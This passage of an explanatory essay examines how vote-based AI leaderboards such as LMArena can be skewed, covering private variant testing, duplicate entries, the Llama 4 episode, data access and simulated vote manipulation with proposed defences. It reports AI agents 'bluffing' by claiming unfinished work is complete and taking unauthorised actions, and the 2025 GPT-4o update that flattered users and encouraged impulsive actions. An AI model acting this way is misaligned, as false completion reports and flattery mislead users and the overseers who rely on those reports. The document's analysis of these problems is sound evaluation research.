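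Harder requests may give models more chances to make mistakes, which would widen the gaps even if voters were no better at noticing those mistakes. The expert label also describes the request, not the person, so a student who pastes in a research question counts as an expert. Still, the resulting order looks reasonable. Five models on the expert ranking also appear in GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, and both put them in the same order except for two adjacent models that are swapped. However, LMArena chose this comparison itself, and five models are too few to show much.

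LMArena also sorts requests into 23 occupational fields. When it gave the eight largest fields equal weight, so that programming no longer dominated, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, followed by Claude Opus 4.1. These fields describe the topic of a request, which may have little to do with the voter's job.

Scale AI runs its own ranking, Showdown, and has its users' résumés. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that people's professions affected which models they preferred, beyond any effect of the topic of their requests. The comparisons came from 108,176 requests, according to Scale Labs. Scale AI sells data labelling to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of voters matters.

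Showdown's results also differ from Arena's. GPT-5 Chat ranked first on Showdown in September 2025, according to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, but 11th when LMArena weighted its eight fields equally that autumn. Besides having different voters, Showdown offers its comparisons during ordinary conversations and corrects for how long an answer takes to load.

### Rankings weighted by the user's needs

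Readers could also decide which votes should count. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people choose the topics they care about, weight each one and see how the ranking changes. They tested it with ten people with experience developing or evaluating AI, and concluded that it helped people judge models for their own purposes. They didn't test whether those people then chose better models. Weighting by topic also leaves the original votes unchanged, so it can't correct a preference for wrong answers that look convincing.

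People who ask for the same thing can also have different tastes. Fradkin and colleagues used their estimates to simulate users choosing among answers from ten models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most appeal on average, but for 53% of simulated users another model was the best single choice. If a service picked from all ten answers using the user's known tastes, its choice would beat Gemini's answer 65% of the time. On average, the models it picked had lower benchmark scores than Gemini.

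Much of that improvement comes from having ten answers to choose from. Picking the most suitable of ten Gemini answers would also win 61% of the time against a single one. Someone who uses a ranking has to choose a model before seeing any answers. A service that chose the model at that point, having learned a user's tastes from 40 earlier choices, would win only 53% of the time. A personal ranking might therefore help most users only a little, and those with unusual needs more.

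### Measuring agents at work

Agent Arena collects evidence from longer tasks, such as building a website or researching a question. Arena randomly assigns a model to each session without telling the user which one. The user works with that one model instead of comparing two answers, and Arena measures how the work goes.

Arena began with five signals. Three measured whether the user marked the task as successful, praised the work more than they complained about it, and accepted the model's corrections. The other two measured how quickly the model recovered from errors in its commands and how often it tried to use a tool that didn't exist. Arena had dropped the signal for nonexistent tools by November 2026. The overall score averages the signals and compares each model with the average model.

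Arena (2026) had data from nearly 1.8 million sessions and 49 models by 13 August. Claude Opus 5 was first, with a net improvement of 12.2% over the average model, compared with 10.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. People mostly asked for things they could use. Writing code was the largest category, making up 17.5% of 160,480 tasks in one week.

A user who tries to run a finished program is more likely to find mistakes than one who only reads an answer. But most of the score still depends on what users notice. Arena found that agents sometimes present unfinished work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who doesn't notice might mark the task as a success. Arena's separate Alignment Index is meant to catch this by counting false claims of completion. It also counts actions that the user didn't authorise and cases where a model attributes something to the user that the evidence contradicts.

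### When approval becomes a training target

Using approval to train a model, as well as to measure it, can make the model flatter its users. This happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

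OpenAI was using reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, it thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also suspected that the model's memory of past conversations sometimes made the problem worse, so the thumbs-up data were probably one cause among several.

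A bias that hardly affects a ranking can matter much more in training. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 80% of candid answers and 82% of flattering ones. Someone comparing two models could reasonably ignore such a small difference. But training repeatedly moves a model towards whatever gets the higher rating, so the difference can lead to a lot of flattery unless another reward counteracts it.

User approval also misled OpenAI when it tested the update. The small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, and the automated tests looked good. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout finished on 25 April. By 27 April OpenAI had seen the problem and changed the model's instructions, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

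The experts were right this time, although we would be less likely to hear about a case in which testers had a vague worry and nothing went wrong. OpenAI said it would be prepared to block future releases over such concerns, even if the measured results looked good.

Chen and colleagues found that Arena's "both are bad" votes shift as users' standards rise, and thumbs-up ratings probably do too. Choices between two answers were steadier, but voters could still reward flattery. Fradkin and colleagues found that a positive tone barely matters, which is only slightly reassuring because an answer can agree with a user's mistake without sounding especially positive. Arena's voters also usually judge advice before trying it.

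## How providers can gain an advantage in vote-based rankings

Arena's blind votes keep voters from copying each other. But providers decide which models to enter and can learn from earlier results before entering the next one. If ranking high helps a provider rank high again, cumulative advantage could return even though every vote is blind.

Most of the evidence comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, in which Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data on two million votes, 243 models and 42 providers from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of them work at Cohere, a provider with models on Arena, and they began the project after noticing that one of these models appeared in few contests. Arena published a reply that disputes many of their claims. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, so their numbers are worth checking.

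### Private tests

Providers can test an unreleased model on Arena under a codename and see its score before deciding what to release. Singh and colleagues collected contests from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 models to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Arena's separate ranking for questions about images had another 16 from Meta. The researchers found none from academic labs. These counts are approximate, because models sometimes misidentify their maker.

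Arena published a score only for the version that a provider released, so the provider could test many variants, release the one with the highest score and keep the other scores private.

Singh and colleagues called this an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. Arena replied that its policy had been public since 1 March 2024, when LMSYS (2024) said that providers could test unreleased models anonymously and get the results privately. But Arena also promised to state explicitly that providers could test several variants, which suggests that the old policy hadn't made this clear.

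Arena also denied favouring anyone. It said that any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that large labs tested more because they made more. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. According to Singh and colleagues, Cohere had never tested privately before 2025, when it entered variants to measure how much private testing helps. Equal access is of little use to labs that don't know about private testing or can't afford to make 27 variants.

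### The best of several scores

Suppose a provider tests ten equally good variants whose true score is 1,500 points. Each measured score has a standard error of about 5 points, roughly what Arena's margin of error for Gemini 4 Carbon implies. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be 1.54 standard errors too high, at about 1,508. Each score is an unbiased estimate by itself, but choosing which one to publish after seeing them all introduces the error.

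The table gives the expected gain in points from luck alone, assuming that the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes:

| Votes per variant | Standard error | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.5 | 6 | 16 | 24 |
| 3,000 | 6.1 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| 12,000 | 3.0 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Each additional variant a provider tests adds less to its gain, and collecting more votes steadily shrinks that gain. Arena's own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 in the table. A gain of 8 points would raise a model's expected result against an equal model from 50% to 51%, too small a change for users to notice. But first and second place were only 7 points apart in November 2026, so a gain of that size could easily decide which company can claim first place.

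Singh and colleagues described much larger gains, about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena objected in its technical response, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that their simulation drew scores from a normal curve with an arbitrary spread, and that the spread determined the result. Singh and colleagues' paper now says the simulation used votes and Bradley-Terry scores. The researchers may have revised it after the complaint, which might also explain the two different estimates.

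Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site by entering two identical copies of a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena answered that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That's true, but a provider who can publish the higher of two scores still gains from the noise.

They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. The 38-point gap has a margin of error of about 34 points, so at least part of it is probably real.

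How much of the gain from testing several variants is real depends on how much their true scores differ. Suppose the true scores of ten variants have a standard deviation of 10 points and the measurement error is still 5. The best measured score will then be about 17 points above the average variant's true score, with about 14 of those points real and only 3 due to luck. *Feedback on Figure 7* argues that finding the best model is part of a benchmark's job, and in this example the benchmark mostly does that. The provider has released a model that voters like more than its typical variant. But a rival that could test only one variant has missed a chance to gain 14 points, so private testing can be unfair to companies even when the ranking of the models is nearly right.

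### When fresh votes remove the gain

If Arena calculated a released model's score only from votes cast after the release, luck would no longer raise the score on average, because the provider chose the variant before anyone cast those votes. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about private testing in general. A better variant would still keep its real advantage.

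If Arena pools the test votes with the new ones, the gain shrinks more slowly. With *n* test votes and *m* new ones, the share of the gain that remains is *n* ÷ (*n* + *m*). A model that gained 9 points from luck in 3,000 test votes would keep about 5 after 3,000 new votes and about 1 after 27,000.

Arena said in its reply that it would mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, if the provider had tested more than ten models in parallel. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena marks the score of every model that a provider tested anonymously before release as preliminary until "enough" fresh votes have come in. The policy doesn't say how many votes are enough or whether the old votes still count.

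Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every tested variant's score and limit how many variants a provider could test, for example to three at a time. Arena has done neither. It still shares anonymous test results privately and lets providers test several variants if there is room. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, thought Arena's first public response had skipped the most interesting complaint. He believed the unpublished scores would help people judge how well companies are doing at building useful models. This seems right even if fresh votes remove all the luck, since the scores would still show whether a company needed 27 attempts or two.

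Luck affects exam-based rankings too, even when no provider hides anything, because the leader is whichever model scores highest. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect by repeatedly resampling the questions and ranking the models again. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the two leading models each scored 79.2%, which the paper estimated was 0.9 percentage points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than that. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated overstatement for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

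### Entering the same model more than once

A provider can also gain by publicly entering copies of one model, each with its own votes. Suppose ten providers have equally good models and each enters one, so each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one provider enters five copies instead, it has five of the 14 entries, and its chance rises to 36%.

Hays and colleagues proved that an extra copy helps any model with a reasonable but uncertain chance of winning, provided there are enough models and votes. In their simulation of Arena's rankings as of 1 January 2026, some models rose seven or more places with one extra copy. Most of these models were close to many others. The gains were larger in rankings with fewer votes per pair of models, such as those for coding and expert requests.

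As a defence, they suggest asking each provider to rank its own models in advance. No model could then score higher than one its provider had ranked above it. Suppose a provider enters identical copies A and B and ranks A higher. If A gets 1,500 points and B gets 1,510, B drops to 1,500. If the scores are the other way round, both stand. Either way, the provider's best score is A's, so the provider gains almost nothing by entering B.

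The method works less well when providers have a reason to rank their own models untruthfully. For example, a company might have an open-weight model that could lead the open-weight ranking and a closed model that is slightly better. If the company ranks them truthfully, an unlucky score for the closed model would lower the open model's score too. Hays and colleagues therefore also describe versions that apply the limit only within each leaderboard, or only when two models' margins of error overlap.

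### The Llama 4 episode

In early April 2025, Meta's new open-weight model, Llama 4 Maverick, reached second place on Arena. The news site 404 Media reported in *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* that users were confused because they didn't think it was better than the models ranked below it. This was probably because the version on Arena was slightly different from the one Meta had released. Meta had "optimized" the Arena version "for conversationality".

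Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised (quoted in Willison, 2025). It released more than 2,000 of the model's contests for people to inspect, and said it would add the public version to the ranking and update its policy.

The votes may have been quite accurate about the model that voters saw. New votes wouldn't have exposed the problem, because they would have gone to the same customised version, so this problem differs from lucky selection. The episode shows that a large provider thought a high rank was worth making a special version for, and it suggests that tuning a model to please Arena's voters can work.

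Arena's rules now require a provider that wants a score on the day of an early release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. The provider must also make the model generally available within two weeks and keep it available for at least 30 days. If the two models differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. These rules should stop providers from showing voters one model and selling another, but a provider can still release the version that voters like best.

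### Who gets the votes and the data

Arena doesn't show all models equally often. For each provider, Singh and colleagues measured the largest share of a day's contests that included any one of its models. That share was 34% for Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3% for Reka, a small company. These figures come from each provider's peak day, so typical differences were probably smaller.

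Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the largest labs often have several of those models. The April 2026 version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still mentioned extra contests for new and leading models. The current version says only that each public model's chance of appearing is "typically uniform", with adjustments for the leaderboard's integrity and users' experience.

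An early lead can therefore bring a model more exposure, much as it did in Music Lab's sorted column. The exposure doesn't raise the model's score, but it gives the provider more data.

Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. They put the share for closed models at 61.4%, for open-weight models at 29.7% and for fully open-source models, whose makers publish more than the weights, at 8.9%. Arena objected to the 8.9% figure and said that open models made up 40.9%. The paper's two shares for open models add up to 38.6%, so the disagreement is mostly about what counts as "open".

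If the rest of the 243 models were closed, a closed model received about 1.7 times as much data as an open one on average. That advantage is clear, but much smaller than the 68-fold gap the researchers emphasise between four large companies and a few leading academic and non-profit labs. Those labs also enter far fewer models.

Arena also removes models from its contests. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, though the official list of retired models included only 47. This affected 80% of closed models and 88% to 89% of open ones.

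Removing a model can distort scores if visitors' requests change afterwards. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. When D was removed before the second kind became common, its score rested mostly on the first kind, and the order of all four models changed. The simulation shows what could happen, but its models differ much more sharply between tasks than most real ones do.

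Real votes suggest a smaller effect. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) recalculated the ranking from a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes, leaving out certain models. Leaving out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had taken part in the most contests, moved six others by one to three places. Leaving out a whole family of models moved others by up to four places, though some of that movement was no more than chance would produce. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues recommended, but hasn't adopted their proposal to retire equal shares of open and closed models.

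### Training on Arena's data

Data from Arena could help a provider because some requests recur. Singh and colleagues analyzed 197,217 requests that Arena sent to Cohere's models. Of those from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, and about 9% appeared in nearly the same words.

Preparing for repeated requests can't raise a model's rating much on its own. If these requests make up 9% of all contests and preparation raises the model's win rate on them from 50% to 60%, its overall win rate rises by 0.9 percentage points, which is worth about 6 rating points. A provider would gain more if the data also taught its model what kind of answer Arena's visitors like.

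To test this, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model. They kept the amount of training the same and changed only the share of examples that came from Arena. They then compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena's visitors, using GPT-4o as the judge. They also gave each copy MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects:

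| Share of training examples from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which is the "112%" gain in the paper's summary. The experiment has some bearing on Arena, since Singh and colleagues report that Arena-Hard's rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's. In its reply to the paper, Arena said the experiment has none, because it used a fixed set of questions and no human votes. The correlation comes from comparing different companies' models, so it doesn't guarantee that if training raises a model's win rate with GPT-4o as the judge, it will raise it as much with human voters.

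Singh and colleagues take the flat exam scores as a sign that the model was overfitting, or learning to do well on Arena without becoming better in general. A more generous explanation is that MMLU measures knowledge, and a model can become much better at answering people's questions without learning new facts. Testing the three copies with people who had never used Arena would help distinguish between the two explanations.

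Larger companies probably have more Arena data than the researchers used, but they also have plenty of conversations from their own products. Arena data may therefore matter most to small labs, which usually get the least of it. A provider that runs its own model sees every request Arena sends to the model. According to Singh and colleagues, a provider whose model ran on another company's servers could ask Arena for only 20% of the data involving its models.

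### Incentives to tune for a leaderboard

Providers can build models around a ranking without breaking any rules. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models the competition as a game in which each developer divides its effort between skills such as coding and writing. A developer's payoff is its average chance of beating its rivals, weighted by how much each skill counts, minus the cost of the work.

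Suppose a month's work would raise a developer's win rate by 4 percentage points in coding or 3 in writing. If coding makes up 30% of the ranking and writing 50%, working on coding adds 1.2 points overall and working on writing adds 1.5. To rank higher, the developer should work on writing, even if its customers mostly write code. On Arena, the weights depend on what visitors ask, so visitors' interests can affect which skills developers improve.

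Raman and colleagues show that a shared ranking needn't make all models alike. Developers who are good at different things may do better by specialising. In Arena's category scores from March 2024 to September 2026, some strengths and weaknesses lasted throughout. Cohere's models, for instance, were always better at creative writing than their overall scores would suggest. Developers also improved more where they were further behind. An extra 10 points behind the leader was associated with about 5 points more improvement in the next release. Developers may have been responding to the ranking, but the same pattern would appear if weaknesses were simply easier to fix.

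Another 2026 paper, *Leaderboard Incentives* by Yatong Chen, Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt, studies developers who train their models for a particular benchmark. According to Fleisig and colleagues, it analyses "tune-before-test" as a remedy. Every model gets the same preparation before the test, so a developer gains less by preparing its own model in advance. This would be hard to apply to Arena, because most leading models are closed and only their developers can train them further.

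The way a leaderboard combines scores can also make tuning harder. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calculated how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train a model on to reach first place. On a suite of 24 reasoning tasks with 4,507 models, the typical model would have to be trained on 13 tasks if the ranking used the average score, but 22 if it used the average share of rivals that a model beat.

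### Deliberate manipulation

Fleisig and colleagues also simulated dishonest attempts to raise a model's rank, using the same public Arena votes, which covered 55 models. They allowed up to 10,000 extra votes, about a tenth of the total, or up to ten extra entries:

| Method | Largest rise |
|---|---|
| Insincere votes | 20 places |
| Requests chosen to favour one model | 15 places |
| Extra models that help one competitor | 15 places |
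| Chosen requests and extra models together | 45 places |

These are the best results for any model, and most gains were much smaller. Even the combined method raised only nine models by more than ten places. Models just below a group with similar scores were the easiest to move, since gaining a few points can put them above many others.

The number of dishonest votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes in the ranking. Arena's text ranking has about 90 times as many votes as this dataset, so the largest rises there would take about 900,000 dishonest votes. Arena's smaller rankings are more vulnerable. Fleisig and colleagues didn't try any of this on the live site, where Arena's checks might have caught them, and their results don't show that any provider has done it.

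They suggest several defences:

- **Against insincere votes**, a site could require voters to log in, and look for people whose votes nearly always help the same model.
- **Against chosen requests**, it could sort requests into groups, such as languages, and give each group a fixed weight.
- **Against extra models**, it could limit similar entries, or give more weight to wins by models that do well overall. In the simulation, this reweighting cut the largest rise from 15 places to 8, but the average rise stayed at just under 3.

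Some of these defences have drawbacks. Requiring people to log in would probably reduce the number of honest votes, and weighting every language equally would make the ranking less representative of what visitors ask. Arena could reasonably accept a few small manipulations to avoid these drawbacks, provided it can stop large ones.

### Can a lead sustain itself?

A provider's lead could feed on itself if a high rank brought users, money and data, and these helped to build the next model. The evidence for each step varies a lot:

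| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A high rank brings more users | An association only |
| More users bring more money | Likely for paid models, but nobody seems to have measured how much of it is due to rank |
| A high rank brings more data from Arena | Arena's stated practice and Singh and colleagues' estimates |
| Data from Arena raises scores | One experiment with a small model and an automated judge |
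| Money and customers' data improve the next model | Plausible, but not measured for this purpose |

Among users, the evidence linking rank to use comes from Raman and colleagues, who matched Arena scores with the use of models on OpenRouter. Models within 150 points of the leader accounted for 70% of the text. This is weak evidence that rank matters, because 150 points is a wide band and people may choose these models for their quality without looking at Arena. A better test would compare two top models whose scores are within the margin of error. Luck partly decides which one ranks first, so a later difference in their use would show how much first place affects use.

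Even if every step works, the result would differ from a lucky hit in Music Lab, where an early lead brought a song more downloads without making it any better. A provider that spends its extra money well does build a better model, much as Merton's famous universities attracted better students and then did better research. The ranking could therefore be accurate at every moment, even if luck helped decide which company could build the best model.

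So far, the leaders don't seem to be widening their lead. Raman and colleagues found that between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the first and tenth models on Arena shrank by 53%, and the gap between the first and fiftieth shrank by 66%. The number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. Some of the narrowing may have come from voters rejecting both answers more often, which pulls scores together, but that could hardly explain all of it.

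Use has also spread more evenly across developers. Raman and colleagues measured this with an effective number of developers, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared market shares. Three developers with 50%, 30% and 20% of the market count as about 2.6 equal-sized developers. On OpenRouter, the effective number rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. Being ahead may still help a developer stay ahead, but if so, something stronger has outweighed that effect, perhaps how easily developers can catch up once a rival has shown what is possible.
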